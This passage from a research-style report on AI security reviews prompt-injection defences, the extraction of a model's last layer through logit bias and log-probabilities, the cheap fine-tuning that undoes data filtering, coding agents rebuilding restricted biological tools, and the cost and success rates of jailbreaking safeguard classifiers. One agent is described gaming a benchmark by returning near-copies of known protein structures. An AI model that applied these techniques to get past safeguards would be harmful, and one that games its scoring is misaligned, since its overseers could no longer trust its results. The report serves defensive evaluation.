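| Stronger attacks, 2026 | 17.6% | 16.7% |

The safeguards stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on the first test, and about a twentieth on the second. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic also changed the model's reasoning settings and how it judged success. Still, someone who kept using the 1.4% figure would have badly overestimated how well Opus 4.5 resisted the newer attacks.

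Newer models and safeguards did much better on the stronger test. Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 3.8% of the time without added safeguards and never with them. Against Fable 5, another Anthropic model, they succeeded 0.3% of the time with the safeguards, always in low-severity scenarios. Anthropic had also kept its original test, but none of these newer models failed it even without the added safeguards. The company retired it because it could no longer show whether the next model was safer.

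The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the same attackers might still succeed in up to about 2.3% of all such scenarios, at 95% confidence. But they are not a random sample of what future attackers will try, and Anthropic itself calls prompt injection "a moving target".

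*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) is Google's account of its own work. The contest organisers, Dziemian and colleagues, provide an outside comparison of two generations of Gemini. When they replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the contest, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none against Gemini 3 Pro, so the drop is probably larger than it would have been in a fresh contest.

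OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models on attacks their testers find, but the number of attacks can be a misleading measure of how good that training is. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which one automated tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another found 4,282. Researchers retrained a copy of the model on each set and tried three new attacks on both copies. At worst, the attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger set and in 11 against the other. The tools had probably kept rewording the same few attacks. The test was small, but the pattern held in three of the four set-ups.

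### Limiting what an agent may do

A detector of malicious text needs retesting whenever attackers find new wordings, but limits on an agent's actions depend much less on wording. An agent with no means of sending data out cannot forward an inbox to a stranger, whatever instructions the stranger's email contains. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that restrict agents' actions and prevent untrusted text from determining them. NIST notes in a request for information (Federal Register, 2026) that some organisations already apply least privilege, giving a program only the access it needs.

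EchoLeak shows a weakness in relying on such limits. Copilot could not send emails on its own, and its interface blocked connections to unapproved addresses, but the data got out through an approved Microsoft service. A limit works only if its designers have found every route out. However, once Microsoft had closed this route, an attacker could not have reopened it by rewording the email, whereas a detector would have had to recognise each new version.

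Limits also make an agent less useful. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft introduced an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts, but Copilot may then miss relevant information. OpenAI recommends using Atlas without logging in to websites where possible, but a logged-out agent can't manage the user's calendar. Asking a person to approve each action takes time, and people may stop reading the requests.

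Narrower limits can interfere less with an assistant's work. Suppose a company's assistant sends 90 messages a day to colleagues and 10 to outsiders. If a person must approve only the outside messages, the other 90 go out without delay, and a hijacked assistant can't email files to an outsider without approval. It could still send a colleague a fraudulent request, so the company accepts some risk in return for speed.

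Detection can also stop an agent from completing its tasks. PromptGuard, one of the filters that Nasr and colleagues got past, discards any document it flags. In the November 2026 experiment, it blocked most injections under one attack, but the agent finished only 16% of its users' tasks because the filter had removed necessary data. The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, instead trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks against PIPETTE succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and the agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded in up to 10% of the hardest cases.

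Limits on what an agent can do seem likely to stay effective longer than detectors as new attack methods appear. This advantage largely disappears when the agent gains a new tool, because the tool may give it the ability that the limit was meant to withhold.

### New dependencies as a trigger

A rule that requires review of new tools and data sources should also cover new accounts and the removal of a confirmation step. When Anthropic made its browser agent generally available, it also let the agent act without approval for every step and had a classifier check each action against the user's request. Anthropic sensibly published new test results with the change, because the earlier results were for an agent under closer human supervision.

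Testing takes more work as an agent gains connections. CAISI's test of public attacks on GLM-5.2 combined four malicious tasks with three places to hide instructions (emails, calendar entries and documents), for a total of 12 combinations. Adding web pages as a fourth place would mean four more. The tailored attacks covered only one combination, and repeating that more demanding test for every new connection could take far longer. A company with limited time could start with the combinations in which a stranger's text can lead to a payment, a leak or code execution.

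Connectors from other companies are harder to cover because their developers can change them without telling the agent's owner. The owner can keep each connector at a fixed version and treat every update as a new dependency. This adds reviews and delays security fixes, so the owner may have to install an urgent fix first and run the full re-test within days.

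## Wider access: API outputs, fine-tuning and released weights

The risk of attack also changes when a provider lets outsiders see or alter more of the model. Many providers offer only text, through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the model. Each level of access in the table adds to the abilities listed above it.

| Level of access | What outsiders gain | Safeguards it removes | What the provider keeps |
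|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Prompts and answers | None | Refusal training, filters, rate limits, monitoring, the power to close accounts |
| Output probabilities | The probabilities of the likeliest next words | Some secrecy about how the model is built | All of the above |
| Fine-tuning service | Further training on the user's own data | Refusal training, if the new training undoes it | Filters, rate limits, monitoring, checks on the training data |
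| Open weights | The whole model, to run and alter anywhere | Filters, rate limits, monitoring, the power to withdraw access | Only the effect of leaving things out of the training data, until someone puts them back |

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new data, does the most damage to safeguards inside the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer consistently defeat existing methods of making a model resist tampering. A provider that runs a fine-tuning service can reject dangerous training data, but this may not be enough, because a model can also gain dangerous abilities from training in ordinary science or computer security (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The provider still runs the altered model on its own computers,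 so it can screen the answers or shut the model down.

### What two API features revealed

OpenAI and Google did not publish the dimensions of their leading models, but outsiders could work out one of those dimensions using two API features. The first gave users the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). The second, logit bias, let users raise or lower the score of any token, which developers do for harmless purposes such as keeping answers to a fixed format. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an outsider could combine the two features to recover a model's complete list of token scores, and could use many such lists to recover its entire last layer.

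The last layer turns a short list of numbers inside the model into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W × g,

where g is the short list, with h numbers, z is the list of scores, with one for each of l tokens, and W is a table of l × h fixed weights. The smallest LLaMA model, for example, has h = 4,096 and l = 32,000. The number h is the model's width, and it tends to be larger in models with more parameters.

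The list of scores can vary in only h independent ways, however long it is. Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens. Each reply's five scores are then a mixture of the same two patterns. Two different replies normally determine both patterns, so every later reply is a combination of the first two. An outsider who sees that the third reply is such a combination learns that the width is 2. Carlini and colleagues checked the method on Pythia-1.4B, an open model, and found that the number of independent replies stopped growing at 2,048, the model's true width.

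The same lists of scores also reveal W itself, apart from an unknown change of coordinates that no number of queries can resolve.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
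| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the experiment, and it confirmed that all five widths were correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the two models still in use, and they did not extract the last layers of the three newer models.

The stolen layer is a small part of a model. In the smallest LLaMA it would be 32,000 × 4,096 weights, about 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical harm in losing it and no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers. The attack mattered mainly because earlier ones this precise had worked only on small networks, and providers had reason to assume that their APIs leaked nothing exact about a large one. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) is a theoretical study of stealing whole models, but much simpler ones, such as the hidden Markov models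 that early language systems used.

Carlini and colleagues told every provider they knew to be vulnerable, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs before the paper came out. The paper describes these changes as similar to its own recommendations, without giving each company's exact changes. One recommendation was to stop users from combining logit bias with log-probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive, though still only about $120 for babbage. Removing logit bias altogether would block every version of the attack in the paper but would hurt developers who rely on that feature. Other recommendations were to add noise to the scores or to replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens.

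Both companies could withdraw access because the models ran on their own computers, where a change applies to every user at once. A provider can also withdraw a whole model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after an export-control order, but nobody can withdraw published weights from every user.

### Testing the worst case before releasing gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated the harm of a release by measuring how often the model refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that this tests the published model, whereas a determined attacker will use an altered one. So before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, they altered the larger version by training it to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks.

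The assumed attacker has technical expertise, a seven-figure computing budget and the ability to collect specialist data, but could not build a model of this quality from scratch. The last assumption is sensible, since someone who could build one would gain little from the release.

OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals almost to zero without reducing its general abilities. OpenAI then trained the model to answer biology questions using a web browser. On a test of long written answers about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version outscored human experts. The altered version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Evaluators could have learned almost nothing about either result by counting refusals.

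OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company tested, before release, whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI compared an altered version of the model with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below this level. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It did worse than o3 on the cyber evaluations. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity.

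The second question was whether the release would add much to what attackers could already do with other open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The altered version generally scored highest, beating DeepSeek's R1 by about three to five points in the SecureBio tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to biological capabilities. They had not given the other open models the same hostile training, so the true difference was probably smaller.

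This kind of comparison can miss a large total increase when many developers use it. Suppose each of ten successive releases scores three points higher than the best open model before it. Each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they have raised the score available to attackers by 30 points. The first question is a necessary check on the second because it uses a fixed threshold.

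The estimate for gpt-oss has also become dated since August 2025. Better fine-tuning methods may get more out of the same weights, but stronger open models have raised the baseline, so gpt-oss probably adds less harm than it did. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent open models matched the cyber capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. OpenAI can repeat its test, but if the result is worse, it cannot recover the copies that people have downloaded. An open-weight developer therefore has to allow for later improvements in attacks before release, by requiring a wider margin below the threshold than a closed model would need.

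### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering its training data. EleutherAI, a research group that took part in the *Deep Ignorance* study, argues in a blog post about the study that refusal training and input filters are plausible safeguards only where users must go through an interface the developer monitors. Data filtering does not depend on such an interface, and the evidence that it reduces dangerous knowledge is fairly good. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33%.

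O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data. They flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A milder filter used a second model to check some flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge and lost no measurable ability elsewhere. They also resisted further training on such material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

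The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A second safeguard helped with this, but none of the tested combinations of safeguards withstood an attacker who used both fine-tuning and supplied information.

The University of Oxford's announcement of the work (2025) was more optimistic, quoting one of the researchers as saying that a filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiments support this only up to the amount of training they used, and that much training is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, an AISI study by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), estimates that one such training run costs about $50, or roughly ten hours on a high-end processor, assuming the attacker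 already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. "Ten times as long" fairly described the progress over earlier safeguards, but it was not an estimate of how hard the filter was to undo.

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues published their own experiments on protein language models, which learn patterns in the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Researchers use these models to predict, among other things, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and their preferred safeguard has been to filter viral data out of the training data. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins.

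Filtering worked better on larger models. Predictions of mutation effects improved from the smallest model to the largest for both viral and non-viral proteins. The filtered models got 99% of the usual improvement on non-viral proteins and an average of 36% on viral ones. The effect varied widely among viral families. Much of the lost performance was on one family, the retroviruses, and the filter made almost no difference for some others.

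The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. The table gives the cost of restoring the filtered models' ability to fill in hidden parts of viral proteins, converted at the study's rate of $4 per hour for an H100 processor.

| Parameters | Cost of undoing the filter |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under $0.15 |
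| 150 million | About $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | About $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 |

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of restoring a model could become a real obstacle at much larger sizes. The cost rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters between the two largest sizes. If that continued, which nobody has tested, restoring a model with 30 billion parameters would cost about $500 to $800, which might deter a curious student but probably wouldn't deter a determined group.

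These costs leave out the work of finding the data, though most of the relevant protein data is public. Cheaper methods than full fine-tuning may exist. The study used one family of models and trained each version only once. It tested skill with viral proteins, which is only an indirect measure of the ability to cause harm. Within these limits, the result agrees with AISI's own summary that filtering is effective and selective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

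The protection a filter offers can therefore vary greatly with the level of access. An attacker using a text-only API cannot retrain the model, so the provider's main remaining concern is information supplied in the prompt. An attacker who has the weights may be able to remove the filter for $80. A developer that first offers a filtered model through an API and later releases the weights needs a new risk estimate at the time of release, even if the model is identical.

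### Agents that rebuild restricted tools

Access limits are especially important for specialised biological models. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that these models cannot refuse a request because they cannot detect the user's intent. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose several tiers of access, which would keep such tools from malicious users and let developers oversee their use.

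This protection depends on how hard it is to build a substitute. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (Frontier Model Forum, July 2026) lists copying a tool and circumventing its safeguards among the ways AI agents might increase biological risk. AISI and SecureBio tested copying in *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) by asking coding agents to build working versions of three published tools from a description.

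Only one of the three programs was restricted, a commercial one for designing molecules that the researchers do not name. Its developers have published a paper but no code or weights. The other two are public. ProteinMPNN finds an amino-acid sequence to fit a given protein shape, and RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three, generates new protein structures.

Each agent received training data and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper. It had 12 hours on one mid-range graphics processor, without internet access. Four agents made three attempts at each tool under each condition, 72 in total. The researchers scored each result on one main measure, as a percentage of the original tool's score. The table shows the averages for agents that had the full text.

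| Agent | Restricted molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6% (invalid) |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's result for RFdiffusion3 is invalid because the agent built a program that looked up known protein structures and returned near-copies of them. Claude Opus 5's best attempts reached about 60%, but almost none of their structures contained a sheet-like fold that appeared in 98 of the 100 from the original tool. Muthupandiyan and colleagues do not count any of the attempts as a clear success. The agents may have lacked time, since the tool's published training code scored zero under the same limits.

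The scores above 100% also call for some caution, because the agents focused on the one measure being scored, while the original developers wanted a generally useful tool. For the restricted program, that measure was the share of generated molecules that are chemically valid. A valid molecule may be useless, and the original program also has functions that the test did not cover. The result shows that agents can rebuild one part of one restricted tool, not that they can defeat access restrictions in general.

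Some of the agent's success with ProteinMPNN may come from recalling its code, which has been public since 2022. An automated check found signs of recall in 17 of 24 attempts, compared with 3 of 24 for the restricted tool. The restricted tool's results are therefore better evidence that the agent can rebuild a tool without recalling its code, although that tool's test was the easiest.

Attempts cost an average of $13 for the restricted tool, $19 for ProteinMPNN and $31 for RFdiffusion3, including the agent and the processor. By comparison, retraining an open version of AlphaFold2, a much larger protein tool, had taken dozens of academics. Publishing less detail might not help much either. With only the abstract, the agents scored an average of 84.5% for ProteinMPNN, compared with 92.2% with the whole paper. For the restricted tool, having only the abstract made almost no difference.

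More outsiders could now build a substitute for the molecule tool, even though its code was still secret and its developers had not admitted any new users. Suppose a developer turns away 100 people a year, and two of them have the skill to build a substitute. The restriction holds back the other 98. If coding agents enable 60 of the 100 to build one, the restriction holds back only 40. The developer's own records would not show this change, so the developer should repeat a test like this one whenever a stronger coding agent appears.

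Agents can weaken other restrictions in similar ways. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that seven agents could choose suitable biological tools and begin to operate them, which reduces the expertise a user needs. *Five Things*, from the newsletter mattsbiodefense (2026), quotes a case study by the research organisation GovAI in which an AI engineer with no background in biology used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fine-tune a model on viral data that its developers had left out. The work took place over two days in March 2026. Maiwald and colleagues excluded the attacker's skill from their cost estimate, and an agent can supply part of that skill.

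Developers can train agents to refuse such work. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also tried to test Claude Fable 5, but it refused. Refusals help only while every sufficiently capable agent refuses, but Kimi K3, which has open weights, reached 92% on ProteinMPNN. Even if its developer had trained it to refuse, users could probably have trained the refusals away.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* recommends restricting tools to verified users as part of a layered defence. It describes this restriction as more robust against coding agents than data filtering or refusals. The test of the restricted molecule tool suggests that such limits will also need regular review. Controls on training data may be harder to get around. The agents in AISI's test were given the data they needed, so the test did not measure how they would have done without it. Maiwald and colleagues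 found that their models needed data from a viral family to predict its proteins well. These controls can apply only to data that is not yet public, which for proteins is mostly data that laboratories have not yet collected.

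## Jailbreak testing of frontier-model safeguards, 2025–2026

Providers that keep their models' weights private can surround the models with filters, and since early 2025 several organisations have measured how much effort it takes to get past them. Testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across most harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons. Someone trying to build a weapon would need answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one is far less useful to them. Each tester sets its own threshold for "most", and some measure effort in expert hours, others in attempts or dollars.

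### How safeguard classifiers work

A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens requests or outputs and blocks those it rates as dangerous. An input filter reads the request before the main model answers. An output filter reads the answer, so it can catch harmful content that an innocent-looking request produced. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recommend two further checks. One monitors the model's written reasoning, which may reveal a harmful purpose even when the final answer is encoded or in another language. The other is a probe, which looks for signs of danger in the numbers the model computes internally, as JBShield does. Rewording a prompt is often less likely to fool a probe.

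A classifier scores each request, and the provider blocks those that score above a chosen threshold. Stricter thresholds block more harmless requests because a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can ask nearly the same question. Suppose a chatbot gets a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. One threshold catches 90 of the dangerous requests and blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 1,000. A stricter threshold catches 98 and blocks 1%, or about 10,000, so the provider turns away about 9,000 more harmless requests to stop eight more dangerous ones.

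Using classifiers in sequence can reduce how many harmless requests a system blocks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newer system, which includes probes and two-stage classifiers. In a two-stage design, a first check that uses little compute covers all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second check that uses more. If the first check flags 5% of harmless requests and the second blocks 2% of those, the system blocks only 0.1% of harmless requests.

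Safeguards still block some harmless requests, and a provider may knowingly accept this. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately made the safeguards cautious and acknowledged that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS. Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark measures over-blocking by pairing each of its more than 1,000 adversarial prompts with a harmless one. It reports separate scores for harmful answers and wrongful refusals.

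### Expert hours, from early 2025 to June 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first constitutional classifier system, which the company trained on examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. Red-teamers spent thousands of hours trying to break the system as an attacker would. Graders counted a jailbroken answer only if it covered a minimum number of topics from a list of what a useful answer should include. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration version to the public, and one participant found a universal jailbreak. The company began using such classifiers in a product in May, with Claude Opus 4.

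The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives the time its own experts needed to jailbreak models. In its best-known comparison, jailbreaking one model took about 40 times as much effort as jailbreaking another released six months earlier.

| What the Institute compared | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological requests | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
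| Two recent models from different providers, biological requests | 30 minutes | About ten times as long |
| Non-biological and biological requests to one model | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The 40-fold rise comes from one pair of models and one kind of request, and the other rows show that it is weak evidence about the rest of the industry. The Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It suggests that biological misuse is easier to defend against partly because fewer harmless requests resemble it, so a provider can set a strict threshold without blocking many of them.

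The 10 minutes also partly reflect other people's work, because the expert used a publicly known weakness against the older model but had to invent an attack on the newer one. If someone published that attack before the provider fixed the weakness, the next attacker might need minutes instead of seven hours, even with the same safeguards.

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from the 2025 Gray Swan contest. Those scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The Institute attributes most of the differences to how much effort companies put into their defences. A more capable model may therefore be less resistant than the one it replaces.

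Anthropic's next result was much stronger. CNAS reports that by January 2026, red-teamers had spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on its newer defences and had found some narrower jailbreaks but no universal one. They averaged about two attempts a minute, so most attempts were probably single messages rather than new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues thank FAR.AI, a research non-profit, and the British and American government institutes for testing various versions of the system.

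In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a stronger automated method that CNAS credits with making jailbreaks of closed models easier to find again. In April, the Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The GPT-5.5 finding is consistent with Anthropic's January result, since the company, safeguards and testers all differed, but it means the 40-fold rise in effort was not the start of a steady industry-wide trend.

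The evidence on Fable 5 is harder to interpret. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in the model's documentation that the Institute had developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. On 30 June, after the model's withdrawal, Anthropic said that no universal jailbreak was known. Both statements can be true, because the account of the Institute's work covers the length of the tasks on which the jailbreak succeeded but not the range of harmful requests it unlocked. A jailbreak could work throughout a long agent session and still help with only one narrow kind of request. Anthropic may also have blocked the jailbreak before making its statement. CNAS does not call the jailbreak universal, so it should not be counted as universal without further evidence.

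CNAS recommends rating universality separately from depth, its term for whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a long conversation or an agent's extended task. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a scale with similar distinctions in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft rates a jailbreak of a model's cyber safeguards from zero to three on each of four measures: the capability it adds beyond other available tools, its scope, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

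### FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard

Timm and colleagues, who ran FAR.AI's tests, measured the effort in dollars. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks. An experienced red-teamer built another 500. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

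Every attack was first tested on eight requests in each domain. Those that worked on at least half were tested on 24 more, and those that passed that round were tested on the full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
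|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The expert built half as many attacks as the random search, so the raw counts understate how much expert knowledge helped. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The dollar figures are for the random search, so a skilled attacker with the same tools would probably spend much less to break either model.

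The average cost is the amount FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It excludes the work of building FAR.AI's tools, which the attacker is assumed to have already. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, but an appendix to the technical report estimates $206. The higher figure is for an attacker who wants one jailbreak and confirms that it works on about 100 requests. It also accounts for many of the jailbreaks being near-copies. Both sums are small, but $206 seems the more useful estimate for a real attacker.

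The announcement also claims that $58 bought an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". The technical report contradicts this. A jailbreak had to be universal in only one domain to count, and none of those found for Grok 4.5 was universal in biology. The expert's attacks had produced ten universal biological jailbreaks for the previous version, Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 no longer had that weakness but did no better in the other four domains, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall. Someone who re-tested only the biological safeguards would have concluded that the model had become safer.

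Grading errors may explain part of the biological result. The automated graders rarely counted a failed attack as a success, but they missed 23.6% of the successes that human reviewers identified. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average, below the 75% threshold. In biology, the graders missed a third of the successes, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% on average. Ten biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 did pass, but others may have gone uncounted.

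This problem probably doesn't explain the zeros for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Human reviewers checked 200 answers from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks that the graders had missed.

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, two weeks after its return. By then Anthropic had added a classifier for prompts that seek software vulnerabilities or attack code, which also flags some legitimate coding requests, according to F5, a security company. Fable 5's result of zero therefore applies to stronger cyber safeguards than the model had when researchers reported a jailbreak in June.

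### What an unsuccessful search can show

The $58 figure for Grok 4.5 is based on the cost of jailbreaks that FAR.AI found. The $14,200 figure for Fable 5 is only a lower limit on the cost of a jailbreak, because FAR.AI found none for that model.

Suppose testers draw n attacks at random from a large pool and all of them fail. The share of working attacks in the pool, p, may still be above zero. At 95% confidence, it could be as high as the value for which

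(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n.

If testers try 1,000 attacks without success, up to 0.3% of the pool might still work, or one attack in 333. If each attack costs $10 to test, an attacker drawing at random would spend at least about $3,300 on average to find one that works. This average has no upper limit, because the pool may contain no working attack. If the testers try 10,000 attacks without success, the lower limit rises to about $33,000, although the model hasn't changed.

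The limit therefore depends on the testers' budget as well as on the model. FAR.AI's results support the claim that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs at least 245 times as much for Fable 5 as for Grok 4.5, and at least 51 times as much as for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they can't show whether Fable 5 is better defended than GPT-5.6 Sol. The $14,200 figure is the same for every model and domain in which the search found nothing, although the formula in Timm and colleagues depends on the price per query, which varies between models. The figure is best treated as a rough common floor.

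The figure is also an average, so an attacker who drew from the same pool might find a working attack on the first try. The limit wouldn't apply to someone who used other kinds of attack, because they wouldn't be drawing from that pool.

In April, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. FAR.AI tested the model around the end of June and found none with either random or expert-built attacks. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in the meantime, or FAR.AI's attacks, which were all static, may have been unable to find it. FAR.AI left out adaptive methods because they cost too much to run at this scale, although they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

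The same calculation applies to Anthropic's January result. If the red-teamers had been equally likely to succeed in every hour, 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak would imply an average of at least about 570 hours to find one. Any new method can make that assumption false, and the Institute published one the following month.

FAR.AI accounts for this in its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it published with the leaderboard. The standard requires that no known or easily discovered version of these attacks reliably gets practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails lacks protection that other companies already provide. The standard is less useful for approving strong safeguards than for finding weak ones, because a model that meets it may still be easy to break by other means.

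### Newer models

FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as companies release new models and to revise the standard as attacks improve. Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, already covers some newer releases. It gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past a model's chemical or biological safeguards. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, the rates were 5.7% for chemical requests and 6.2% for biological ones. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chemical rate was 1.4%.

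One successful attempt may unlock only one answer, so these rates do not measure the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak. They also cover only one try. If attempts were independent, 20 would give an attacker about a 69% chance of at least one success on chemical requests to Gemini 4 Neon, and about 25% on GPT-6.2 Astra. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

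Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI companies, including some whose models it ranks. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps editorial control. It publishes the results but keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the tests harder for outsiders to check.

### Longer conversations and one setting

How a tester talks to a model and which settings they use can change the result as much as a new version of the model does. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026), a study from the networking company Cisco, compared single prompts with conversations in which the attacker could respond to a refusal. It tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The table shows six of the results.

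| Model | Attack success, single prompt | Attack success, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look almost equally resistant when tested with single prompts, but attacks in longer conversations succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Opus 4.5.

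The study doesn't isolate the effect of conversation length. An attacker with several turns can start with the best single prompt, so extra turns shouldn't make a capable attacker less successful. Yet the success rate against Nova 2 Lite was 26 percentage points lower in the multi-turn test, most likely because the two tests used different attacks and requests. Those differences may also explain part of the increases for other models.

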